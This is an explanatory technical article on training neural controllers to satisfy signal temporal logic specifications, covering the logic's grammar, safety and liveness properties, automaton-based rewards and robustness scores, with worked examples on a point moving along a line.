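# Training neural controllers to satisfy temporal-logic specifications with robustness losses

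## Controllers, trajectories and specifications written in temporal logic

A controller is a rule that chooses a machine's actions from measurements of its condition, such as how hard to drive a boiler or how far to turn a car's wheels. In a neural controller, the rule is a neural network, which engineers train by adjusting its weights in simulation. Training requires a numerical measure of what the engineers want, usually a reward, which is a number the designer assigns to each moment of a simulated run. With a temporal-logic specification, an engineer instead writes the requirement, such as "always stay clear of the obstacle, and reach the goal within 30 seconds", as a formula in a formal language called signal temporal logic (STL). A program uses the formula to compute a score for how well each simulated run meets the requirement, and training adjusts the weights to raise that score.

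### System, controller and trajectory

Time runs in steps, k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step k the system has a state sₖ, a list of real numbers such as positions and speeds, and the controller outputs an action aₖ, such as a set of motor forces. A function f, the dynamics, gives the next state:

sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ)

During training, f is a model or simulator, called the training dynamics. The controller is a neural network, aₖ = π(sₖ, k; θ), with weights θ. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, give the network the step number k as well as the state, because a task with deadlines may require different actions in the same state at different times.

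The controller maps the starting state s₀ to an action a₀, the dynamics map s₀ and a₀ to the next state s₁, and this repeats until the last step K. The resulting sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_K is the trajectory, written σ. With deterministic dynamics, any number computed from σ is a function of only the weights θ and s₀, and training depends on this.

A point moving along a line makes a convenient small example. Its state is a position x, its action u is a displacement, and its dynamics are xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ. It starts at x₀ = 0. The controller has a single weight θ and steers towards position 3:

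uₖ = θ(3 − xₖ)

Each step closes a fraction θ of the remaining gap, so the position after k steps is 3 − 3(1 − θ)ᵏ. With θ = 0.2, the actions are 0.6, 0.48 and 0.384, and the positions are 0, 0.6, 1.08 and 1.464. The networks that Hashemi and colleagues train have about 120 to 1,700 weights, but the structure is the same.

This is feedback control, since each action depends on the state at that moment. Open-loop control fixes the whole list of actions before the run begins. If the dynamics behave exactly as modelled, replaying the list 0.6, 0.48, 0.384 gives the same trajectory as the feedback rule. Suppose a gust pushes the point back by 0.3 during the first step, so that x₁ is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The fixed list does not correct the error and finishes at 1.164. The feedback rule takes larger steps because the gap is larger, and finishes at 1.272, which recovers about a third of the lost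 distance. Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2020) prefer feedback because an action list computed in advance can fail as soon as a disturbance or a moving obstacle takes the system off the planned path.

The point on the line can be controlled without memory of past states, but for some tasks the current state is not enough. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit region A and then region B. When the robot is between the two, its position does not show whether it has already visited A. A clock helps only partly, because a robot that ran into trouble on the way may not have reached A at the scheduled time. One solution is a controller that depends on the whole history, uₖ = π(x₀, …, xₖ). *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021)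 uses a recurrent network for this, which keeps an internal list of numbers, updates it with each new state and computes the action from it.

### The grammar of signal temporal logic

Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL for checking recorded signals, and much of their early work with it concerned electronic circuits. A typical requirement in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* is that a signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. STL can express this in one line because its formulas nest.

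The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality h(s) ≥ 0 on the state. "The distance to the obstacle is at least 1 metre" becomes distance(s) − 1 ≥ 0. Larger formulas grow from smaller ones by the rules

φ ::= h(s) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | G[a,b] φ | F[a,b] φ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

where a and b are whole numbers of steps with 0 ≤ a ≤ b. G comes from "globally" and means "always"; F comes from "finally" and means "eventually"; U is "until". The notation (σ, k) ⊨ φ means that formula φ is true of trajectory σ at step k. A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true of it at step 0.

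| Formula | True at step k exactly when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| h(s) ≥ 0 | h(sₖ) ≥ 0 | the inequality holds now |
| ¬φ | (σ, k) ⊨ φ is false | not φ |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | (σ, k) ⊨ φ₁ and (σ, k) ⊨ φ₂ | both |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | (σ, k) ⊨ φ₁ or (σ, k) ⊨ φ₂ | at least one |
| G[a,b] φ | (σ, j) ⊨ φ for every j from k + a to k + b | φ throughout the window |
| F[a,b] φ | (σ, j) ⊨ φ for some j from k + a to k + b | φ at least once in the window |
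| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | (σ, j) ⊨ φ₂ for some j from k + a to k + b, and (σ, i) ⊨ φ₁ for every i with k ≤ i < j | φ₂ comes true in the window, and φ₁ holds at every step before that |

Each window is relative to the step at which its formula is evaluated, so the order of nesting matters. F[0,3] G[0,9] φ requires φ to hold for ten consecutive steps, starting no later than step 3. G[0,9] F[0,3] φ requires only that, for each step from 0 to 9, φ holds at that step or within the next three. If φ holds only at every third step, the trajectory satisfies the second formula but violates the first.

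In the "until" formula φ₁ U[5,10] φ₂, the window restricts only when φ₂ must come true; φ₁ must hold from the current step until φ₂ does, including the five steps before the window opens. The table follows Hashemi and colleagues, who require φ₁ at the current step whenever φ₂ comes true later, while Maler and Ničković use a "strict" version in which φ₁ may fail at the current step. "Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations. F[a,b] φ means "true until φ" with the same window, and G[a,b] φ means ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

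Many training methods accept only part of this grammar. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), for example, leaves out "until", "or" and nested temporal operators, because its method has to convert the formula into a particular kind of constraint. When a paper claims that its method "handles STL", it is therefore worth checking which fragment the method covers.

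STL grew out of linear temporal logic, an older language for reasoning about programs. In linear temporal logic, the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" have no time limits and apply to propositions that are true or false at each step. STL ties each proposition to an inequality on a real-valued function of the state and gives each operator a time window (see the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026).

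### The horizon of a formula

To decide whether a trajectory satisfies a formula, one has to simulate far enough. The horizon, written hrz(φ), is the last step that can matter. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, compute it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- hrz(h(s) ≥ 0) = 0
- hrz(¬φ) = hrz(φ)
- hrz(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = hrz(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) = the larger of hrz(φ₁) and hrz(φ₂)
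- hrz(G[a,b] φ) = hrz(F[a,b] φ) = b + hrz(φ)

*On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2014) defines the horizon of "until" as the larger of b − 1 + hrz(φ₁) and b + hrz(φ₂). The first term subtracts 1 because φ₁ has to hold only up to the step before φ₂ comes true.

For the formula F[0,3] G[0,9] (x > 0), the predicate contributes 0 to the horizon, the "always" adds 9 and the "eventually" adds 3, for a total of 12 steps. The ten consecutive states in which x must be positive can start as late as step 3 and so end as late as step 12. The simulation therefore needs 12 transitions, which yield 13 states including the initial one.

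The upper bounds of nested windows add up to give the formula's horizon. Venkataraman and colleagues give the example of a drone that must recharge every 15 minutes during a two-hour mission, which is G[0,105] F[0,15] (at a charging station) with the windows in minutes. The horizon is 105 + 15 = 120 minutes. In discrete time, windows are measured in steps, so their bounds depend on the step length. Dokhanchi and colleagues note that with steps of 0.1 seconds, a half-second window becomes [0,5]. If the drone's simulator advances one second at a time, the two-hour mission takes 7,200 steps, and the controller acts at each step.

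### A requirement for the point on the line

The point must reach position 2 or beyond within three steps, and it must never pass position 3 during that time:

φ = F[0,3] (x ≥ 2) ∧ G[0,3] (x ≤ 3)

The two predicates are x − 2 ≥ 0 and 3 − x ≥ 0. Both halves of the formula have horizon 3, so the whole formula does too, and four positions are enough to decide whether it holds. The first half sets a deadline for reaching something, and the second sets a limit that x must never cross. Most practical specifications combine these two kinds of requirement.

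With θ = 0.2 the positions are 0, 0.6, 1.08 and 1.464. All four are at most 3, so the "always" half is true. None reaches 2, so the "eventually" half is false. The formula requires both halves to be true, so the trajectory violates it.

A larger weight does better. With θ = 0.4 the positions are 0, 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352, and both halves are true. With θ = 1.1 the point jumps to 3.3 on its first step and breaks the limit. The expression for xₖ shows that the formula is true for weights from about 0.31 up to 1 and false for all others. However, a true-or-false result is a poor guide for training. The weight θ = 0.3 ends at 1.971 and narrowly fails, but it gets the same "false" as θ = 0.2, with no indication that the weight should increase.

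### Why a formula in place of a reward

Rewards do supply such a direction, and reinforcement learning depends on them, training a controller by trial and error to collect as much total reward as possible. But the reward is hard to choose. Suppose a designer gives the point on the line 1 unit of reward for each step spent at 2 or beyond and subtracts w units for each step spent past 3. Both terms look sensible, but the good controller, θ = 0.4, collects 1, while the bad one, θ = 1.1, visits 3.3, 2.97 and 3.003 and collects 3 − 2w, which is more than 1 whenever w is below 1. The designer must notice this and raise w. The formula has no such weight, and a trajectory that goes past 3 violates it no matter how many steps it spends past 2.

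This kind of adjustment is normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, when asked, all eight teams that described how they designed the reward for a published driving controller had tuned it by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts do the same in a controlled study. The experts made a mistake much like the one above, judging how good each state and action was on its own, whereas the learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards.

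Language models now write and revise reward code, and their rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. This saves labour, but a high score still doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that 9 of 67 learned controllers for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and that the two human raters judged all nine movements unnatural. A hand-scripted controller that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable reward.

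A formula might not have prevented this. "Reach the far wall within 30 seconds" also allows a robot to hop there backwards, unless someone thought to exclude that. But a formula does state the requirement precisely, including the order of events and the deadlines, in a form that a program can check on any trajectory.

People also misread formulas. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether given STL specifications would always produce winning plans in a simple game of capture the flag. With three possible answers, participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, including ones that allowed their side to lose, and rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. So a controller can do the wrong thing even when it satisfies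 its formula, because the formula itself may be wrong.

### The training cycle

Given a formula, training repeats a short cycle. The program picks a starting state and simulates the controller and the training dynamics together up to the formula's horizon. It scores the trajectory with a number called robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. It then differentiates the score to find how a small change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score. Hashemi and colleagues make these updates with Adam, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each weight, and stop once the score passes a preset threshold. Training covers only a sample of the possible starting states, and positive scores on that sample do not guarantee that the controller will satisfy the formula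 from the others, so Hashemi and colleagues run a statistical test of the finished controller on new trajectories.

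## Safety, liveness and deadlines

The requirement for the point on the line has two parts: x must never pass 3, and x must reach 2 in time. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced names for this difference. A safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually does. The distinction comes from work on concurrent programs, but it also matters for training in simulation, because every simulation has to stop. A finite run can show that a controller has broken a "never", but it can show that a controller has broken an "eventually" only if the requirement has a deadline.

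### The two definitions

Lamport's example of safety was "the program never stops with a wrong answer", and his example of liveness was "the program stops". Exact definitions came later. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport dates the definition of safety to 1984 and the definition of liveness to 1985, when Alpern and Schneider published *Defining Liveness*.

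Alpern and Schneider define a run as an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property P is the set of runs that meet a requirement.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one infinite continuation that puts the whole run in P.

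If a run violates a safety property, there is therefore a step by which an observer could know that it has failed. A liveness property has no such step, because every finite sequence can be extended to one that satisfies it. The definitions ignore the system's dynamics, so these sequences include ones that the machine could not produce. "Eventually reach the goal" is still a liveness property for a robot stuck at the bottom of a shaft, because the definition allows a sequence in which the robot is at the goal one step later.

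Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness, but Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction can be explained without it. Let S be the set of runs whose every finite prefix can be extended to a run in P. S is a safety property because any run outside S has a prefix with no extension in P, so every other run with that prefix is also outside S. Let L consist of P together with all runs outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence can be extended to a run in L. If the sequence has an extension in P, that extension is in L. Otherwise, all its extensions are outside S and therefore in L. Since S contains P, and L adds to P only runs outside S, the intersection of S and L is P.

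An "until" specification without a time window combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "stay in the corridor until you reach the office" requires a robot not to leave the corridor before reaching the office (safety) and to reach the office eventually (liveness). A robot that stands in the corridor forever satisfies only the safety property.

### Four requirements

In the table, an operator without a window has no time limit, as in linear temporal logic.

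| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite run prove a violation? | Can a finite run prove satisfaction? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit the wall | G ¬wall | yes, on impact | no | safety |
| Eventually reach the goal | F goal | no | yes, on arrival | liveness |
| Reach the goal within 30 steps | F[0,30] goal | yes, at step 30 | yes, on arrival | safety |
| Visit A and B again and again | G F A ∧ G F B | no | no | liveness |

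A robot required to visit two places "again and again" must visit each infinitely often. No finite observation can show whether it will, because a robot that has visited neither place for a million steps may still begin its rounds, and one that has made a million rounds may stop.

The surprise is probably "reach the goal within 30 steps", which demands that something good happen and looks like liveness. Suppose a run violates it. Then the 31 states s₀ to s₃₀ all lie outside the goal, and whatever the robot does next comes too late. Every violation is visible by step 30, which makes the requirement a safety property. It is not a liveness property as well, because those 31 states have no satisfying continuation. (Alpern and Schneider note that the only property in both classes is the trivial one that contains every run.)

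The same argument covers every STL formula whose windows have finite bounds, because the first H + 1 states decide such a formula, where H is its horizon. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes the corresponding point about real-time systems, that a promise that something good will happen soon has many characteristics of safety, given that time moves forward. If a clock could stall before the deadline, nobody could show that the deadline had passed. Numbered simulation steps rule this out. Training on the score of a finite-horizon formula therefore means training for deadlines, even where a paper calls the reaching part of its formula "liveness".

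### What a time limit changes

A deadline makes "eventually" stronger. Without one, every positive weight θ takes the point on the line to position 2. With θ = 0.2, which missed the three-step deadline, the point arrives at step 5, and with θ = 0.001 it arrives at step 1,099. But a time limit makes "always" weaker, since G[0,3] (x ≤ 3) does not constrain x from step 4 on. For example, a controller with a clock can take the actions 1.2, 0.72, 0.432 and then 5, which satisfies the formula but puts the point at 7.352 at step 4. A network that takes the step number as input gets no training on the steps after the horizon.

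Practitioners reply that real tasks have deadlines anyway. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, report that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within k steps" for some unspecified k. They also report that satisfying a liveness property is often not acceptable without a bound on the wait. Designers leave k out because it may depend on a system not yet built, or may be very large.

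Leaving out the deadline is riskier than it looks, because every run can satisfy an eventuality even when no single deadline holds for all runs. With θ = 0.4, the point needs 3 steps to reach position 2 from 0, 14 steps from −1,000 and 28 steps from −1,000,000. It arrives from any start to the left, but no deadline covers every start. Kupferman and colleagues therefore propose a "prompt eventually" operator, which requires a common bound to exist but does not specify its value.

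For reaching a goal, then, the practitioners' reply seems right to me in most cases, but it is much weaker for avoidance.

A car should avoid collisions for as long as it drives. Proving an unlimited "never" like this requires an argument that covers all states. For the point on the line, if x is at most 3 and θ is between 0 and 1, the next position x + θ(3 − x) is also at most 3, so the point never passes 3. Barrier functions extend this kind of argument to more complicated controllers. An unlimited "eventually" needs an argument based on progress. While x is below 2, the gap to 3 is more than 1, so each step is longer than θ, and a point that starts at 0 reaches 2 within 2/θ steps, rounded up.

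### Training without a deadline

Simulation alone cannot replace such proofs. After 1,000 steps, the point has not reached position 2 with either θ = 0.001 or θ = 0, yet "eventually x ≥ 2" is true of the first run and false of the second. No finite simulation can confirm that a robot satisfies "visit A and B again and again", because the robot must keep visiting both forever.

Researchers who train for such requirements therefore translate the formula into a Büchi automaton instead of scoring the trajectory as a whole. The automaton is a machine that reads the run step by step and changes state according to which predicates hold. Some of its states are accepting, and a run satisfies the formula if the automaton can visit accepting states infinitely often while reading it. Manganaris and colleagues draw a three-state automaton for a robot that must keep visiting two offices. It returns to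 its accepting state each time the robot completes a round.

The automaton also provides the memory needed to visit A and B. Its state records which visit is due, and the controller reads that state along with the robot's own. Time windows complicate this, so *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adds clocks.

The reward then comes from the accepting states. In the scheme that Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, build on, the controller earns 1 − β at each step in an accepting state and nothing elsewhere. Each step in an accepting state multiplies all later rewards by β, and each other step multiplies them by γ, where β and γ are slightly below 1. A run that is always in an accepting state collects

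(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1

The expected total approaches the probability that a run satisfies the formula as the factors γ and β both approach 1, provided that 1 − γ shrinks much faster than 1 − β.

At any fixed values of β and γ, though, the total is only an approximation, and it can be higher for the wrong controller. Bozkurt and colleagues compare a run that visits an accepting state at each of its first 1,000 steps and never again with a run that visits one every 1,000 steps forever. Only the second run satisfies the formula. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, its total is about 0.10, while the first run's is more than 0.99. With β = 0.99999 and γ = 0.9999999999, the second run's total is about 0.99 and the first's is about 0.01. But a larger β generally makes learning slower and less stable, so they suggest starting with a low β and raising it until training begins to suffer.

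### Making the automaton differentiable

Automaton rewards are also sparse. In a cart-pole task that Bozkurt and colleagues use, the automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition earns a reward. An untrained controller may never take that transition. The simulator's derivatives don't help either, because a predicate that jumps from false to true has no useful slope.

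Their solution is to soften the predicates. Instead of counting g(s) > 0 as true or false, the program gives it a probability of being true:

1 / (1 + e^(−g(s)))

With heights in centimetres, a robot's torso 5 cm above its threshold counts as above it with probability 0.993, and a torso 1 cm below counts as above it with probability 0.27. The program therefore keeps a probability for each state of the automaton and updates these probabilities at every step by matrix multiplication. It gives a reward of (1 − β) times the total probability of the accepting states. A small change in an action now changes the reward slightly, so the program can differentiate the reward with respect to the action.

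A parking problem shows the effect of softening the reward. A car moving at 10 m/s brakes at a constant rate and must stop between 10 and 20 metres ahead, without touching the grass beyond. Braking at 2.5 to 5 m/s² succeeds, and any other rate fails. The original reward jumps at both ends of that range, and softening turns the jumps into slopes. Further from the jumps, the softened reward is still nearly flat, so the learner still depends on accurate derivatives there.

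Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on the cart and on three simulated legged robots, the largest with a 37-dimensional state. Each legged robot had to always keep its torso above a critical height, repeatedly rise above a safer height, and accelerate forward and then stop. They compared SHAC and AHAC, which learn using the simulator's derivatives, with PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that don't, using five random seeds for each. On the cart and the one-legged robot, SHAC and AHAC passed a return of 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million simulation steps. On the cart, all the SAC runs and one PPO run had learned nothing useful after 100 million steps. On the two-legged robot, SHAC and AHAC exceeded 0.9, while PPO produced a worse controller and SAC failed.

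The softened rewards account for much of this. When Bozkurt and colleagues gave SHAC and AHAC the original true-or-false rewards, both mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. When they reduced the formulas to a single "eventually", all four algorithms exceeded 0.9, so the difficulty came from the longer formulas.

These returns are proxies for the probability of satisfying the formula, and they come from finite simulations. Bozkurt and colleagues advise keeping β^H above about 0.05, where H is the number of steps in which the desired behaviour should appear. When β^H is 0.05, a run that visits accepting states for H steps and then never again collects 95% of the maximum return. A high return is good evidence about behaviour within the simulated period but much weaker evidence about behaviour after it.

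### What samples cannot guarantee

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a limit on learning that better rewards can't remove. The guarantee it considers is that a learner will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal controller in any environment with finitely many states, after a number of samples that depends only on the environment's size and the required precision. This guarantee is possible exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether the formula holds.

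The idea behind the proof fits in a tiny example. An agent in state g has two actions. One leads to the goal h with probability p, the other leads to a trap q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The agent does not know which action is which. Until it has seen itself leave g, it can only guess, and a wrong guess means that it will eventually fall into the trap. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

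N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples when p = 0.01 and about 16,000 when p = 0.0001. Since p is unknown and can be as small as one likes, no fixed number is enough. "Never reach q" runs into the same problem, so the obstacle affects unlimited safety properties as well as liveness.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent must reach h within 30 steps and p is one in a million, even the correct action succeeds with a probability of about 0.00003, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most that amount.

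The theorem is a worst-case result for learners that know the environment only through samples. Yang and colleagues point out that a guarantee is possible if the learner knows the smallest transition probability in advance. Discounted automaton rewards avoid the theorem by changing the objective, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that learners can obtain guarantees for these rewards when the discount factor is fixed. Such a guarantee would apply to the discounted reward, which can be higher for a run that stops visiting accepting states than for one that keeps visiting them.

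### Satisfying a formula by avoiding its trigger

The requirement "whenever a request comes, answer it" is written G(request → F answer). Alpern and Schneider observe that a run with no requests satisfies it, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. This is harmless if requests come from outside, but a controller that can influence requests can also satisfy the formula by preventing them. For example, a lift can keep its doors shut so that no passenger can get in and press a button.

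Deadlines don't help here. Suppose that whenever the point on the line is at 1 or beyond during the first three steps, it must reach 2 within two more steps:

G[0,3] (x ≥ 1 → F[0,2] x ≥ 2)

Weights from about 0.13 to 0.24 violate this formula. Larger weights satisfy it because the point moves fast enough. Smaller weights, including θ = 0, satisfy it because the point has not reached 1 by step 3. If training starts at θ = 0.15, the nearest weights that satisfy the formula are the smaller ones, which barely move the point.

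An engineer can close this loophole by also requiring the trigger, here F[0,3] (x ≥ 1), or by having the simulator issue requests that the controller cannot prevent. Counting the test trajectories that contain a request also helps, since a 100% satisfaction rate doesn't show that the controller responds to requests if no trajectory contains one.

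## Robustness as a score of how well a trajectory satisfies a formula

Robustness scores a trajectory with a number instead of a true-or-false answer, which doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large violation. The number's sign shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, and its size indicates how much the trajectory would have to change to reverse that result.

### The recursive definition

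A program computes robustness from the inside of the formula outwards, starting with the values of the predicates. It takes a minimum where several conditions must all hold and a maximum where one is enough. We write ρ(φ, k) for the robustness of a formula φ at step k of a trajectory. The score of the whole trajectory is ρ(φ, 0).

| Formula | Robustness at step k |
|---|---|
| h(s) ≥ 0 | h(sₖ) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, k) |
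| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | the smaller of ρ(φ₁, k) and ρ(φ₂, k) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | the larger of ρ(φ₁, k) and ρ(φ₂, k) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, j) over j from k + a to k + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, j) over j from k + a to k + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | the maximum, over j from k + a to k + b, of min( ρ(φ₂, j), the minimum of ρ(φ₁, i) over k ≤ i < j ) |

In the "until" row, the score for each step j at which φ₂ might come true is the minimum of φ₂'s robustness at step j and φ₁'s robustness at the earlier steps. The formula's robustness is the maximum of these scores over all j.

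*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2006) introduced this recursion for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL whose propositions stand for sets of states. It scored a proposition by the distance from the current state to the edge of its set, negated if the state lies outside. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) extended the recursion to STL and replaced the distance with the predicate's value h(s). Hashemi and colleagues train on this version, which is easier to compute but makes the score depend on how the engineer writes each inequality.

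With θ = 0.2, the point on the line gives these values:

| Step | x | x − 2 | 3 − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.08 | −0.92 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 1.464 | −0.536 | 1.536 |

The goal part, F[0,3] (x ≥ 2), takes the largest value of x − 2, which is −0.536. The limit part, G[0,3] (x ≤ 3), takes the smallest value of 3 − x, which is 1.536. The "and" takes the smaller of the two, so the trajectory scores −0.536.

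A minimum or maximum always returns one of its inputs, so a trajectory's score equals the value of one predicate at one step, with its sign flipped if the formula negates that predicate. Hashemi and colleagues, following earlier work by Abbas and Fainekos, call these the critical predicate and the critical time. Here, the critical predicate is x ≥ 2 and the critical time is step 3.

The critical predicate depends on the weight θ. For θ between 0 and 1, the score is the smaller of 1 − 3(1 − θ)³, from the goal, and 3(1 − θ)³, from the limit. It is −0.029 at θ = 0.3 and 0.352 at θ = 0.4, and it peaks at 0.5 near θ = 0.45, where the point finishes at 2.5, midway between the goal and the limit. Beyond that weight, x ≤ 3 becomes critical and the score falls. The slope at θ = 0.4 is positive, so a slightly larger weight raises the score, but a jump to θ = 0.6 passes the peak and lowers the score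 to 0.192.

### What the sign proves

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula, and it must establish both claims together because negation swaps them.

- **Predicate.** If h(sₖ) is positive, then h(sₖ) ≥ 0 is true. If h(sₖ) is negative, it is false.
- **Not.** If −ρ(φ, k) is positive, then ρ(φ, k) is negative, so φ is false and ¬φ is true. The same argument with the signs exchanged covers the negative case.
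- **And.** If the smaller of two numbers is positive, both are, so both subformulas are true. If the smaller is negative, the subformula it belongs to is false, and so is the conjunction.
- **Or.** If the larger is positive, the subformula it belongs to is true. If the larger is negative, both subformulas are false.
- **Always and eventually.** Over a finite window, these are an "and" and an "or" with one term for each step.
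- **Until.** If the maximum is positive, there is a step j in the window at which φ₂ scores above zero and before which φ₁ always does, so the formula is true. If the maximum is negative, then for every j either φ₂ is false at j or φ₁ is false at some earlier step, so no j will do.

A score of exactly zero does not, in general, determine whether a trajectory satisfies a formula. With θ = 1, the point jumps to 3 and stays there, exactly at the limit, so the trajectory satisfies the requirement φ with a score of 0. It violates ¬φ, but its score for ¬φ is also 0, because −0 = 0. For formulas without negation, built from predicates of the form h(s) ≥ 0, a score of zero does mean satisfaction. Donzé and Maler state that the sign of the score always matches the truth value, counting 0 as positive, but this fails for ¬φ here. A training program can avoid the issue by requiring a score above some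 positive threshold.

### Distance to the nearest violation

Fainekos and Pappas wanted to distinguish trajectories that satisfy a formula comfortably from those that barely satisfy it. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy this requirement, but a little noise is enough to make one of them violate it.

Let the distance between two trajectories be the largest distance between their states at any single step. The signed distance of a satisfying trajectory is its distance to the nearest violating one, and that of a violating trajectory is minus its distance to the nearest satisfying one. The construction that Fainekos and Pappas describe for computing the signed distance directly checks every possible sequence of true propositions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. The recursive score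 takes little computation, and they prove that its absolute value never exceeds that of the signed distance.

The reason is short. Suppose that every predicate value is a signed distance, as x − 2 and 3 − x are, and that every state moves by less than r. Then every predicate value changes by less than r. If several numbers each change by less than r, so do their minimum and maximum, and so does the score of the whole formula. A trajectory that scores r therefore keeps a positive score. With θ = 0.4 the score is 0.352, so any sequence of four positions that stays within 0.352 of 0, 1.2, 1.92 and 2.352 also satisfies the requirement. (How much model error this allows is a separate question, because errors in the dynamics can accumulate from step to step.)

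The score can be smaller than the true distance because a signal violates an "or" only by violating both halves at once. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The nearest edge of each interval is 1 away, so the signal scores 1. But the two intervals together cover −2 to 2, so the true distance is 2. A more extreme case is "always (x ≥ 0 or x ≤ 0)", which no signal can violate, yet a signal that stays at 0 scores 0.

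"Until" and "eventually" contain the same kind of choice, between steps. Fainekos and Pappas consider a two-step trajectory with values 1 and 0.5 that must stay in [1, 2] until it enters [0, 1). It scores 0 because its first value lies on the border between the two sets. But the trajectory still satisfies the formula if that value is slightly lower, since it then enters [0, 1) immediately, and the true distance is 0.5. The score measures how much the trajectory can change and still satisfy the formula at the same step as before. It does not account for satisfying it at a different step. For a satisfying trajectory and a formula that contains only predicates, "and" and "always", there is no such choice, and the score equals the distance.

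Robustness can also understate how far a trajectory is from satisfying a conjunction it violates. A robot at (−1, −1) that must reach x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 scores −1, but the nearest point that satisfies both conditions is the origin, about 1.41 away.

I think these gaps matter less in training than one might expect from the proof, because the bound is conservative. A score of 0.3 may be smaller than the true margin, but never larger. This holds only if the predicates are actual distances, which Donzé and Maler's version does not require.

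### Progress that does not show in the score

Suppose a robot must visit three places before a deadline and misses each by 5 metres, so it scores −5. After some training it reaches two of the places but still misses the third by 5 metres, and its score is still −5. Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), call this the shadowing problem. The score of a conjunction is the minimum of its parts' scores, so raising one part has no effect unless that part was the only lowest one. When all parts are equal, the score rises only if the learner improves all of them at once.

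The same thing happens with positive scores. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that five parts scoring 1 each get the same overall score as one part scoring 1 alongside five scoring 10. It also happens across time, because "always" and "eventually" are minima and maxima over steps. For the point on the line, the positions 0, 0, 0, 1.464 score −0.536, the same as the steady approach with θ = 0.2.

This problem also arises in falsification, where an optimiser searches for inputs that make a system violate its formula, usually by lowering the robustness score. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) notes that the optimiser cannot detect a strictly better test case if the score stays the same.

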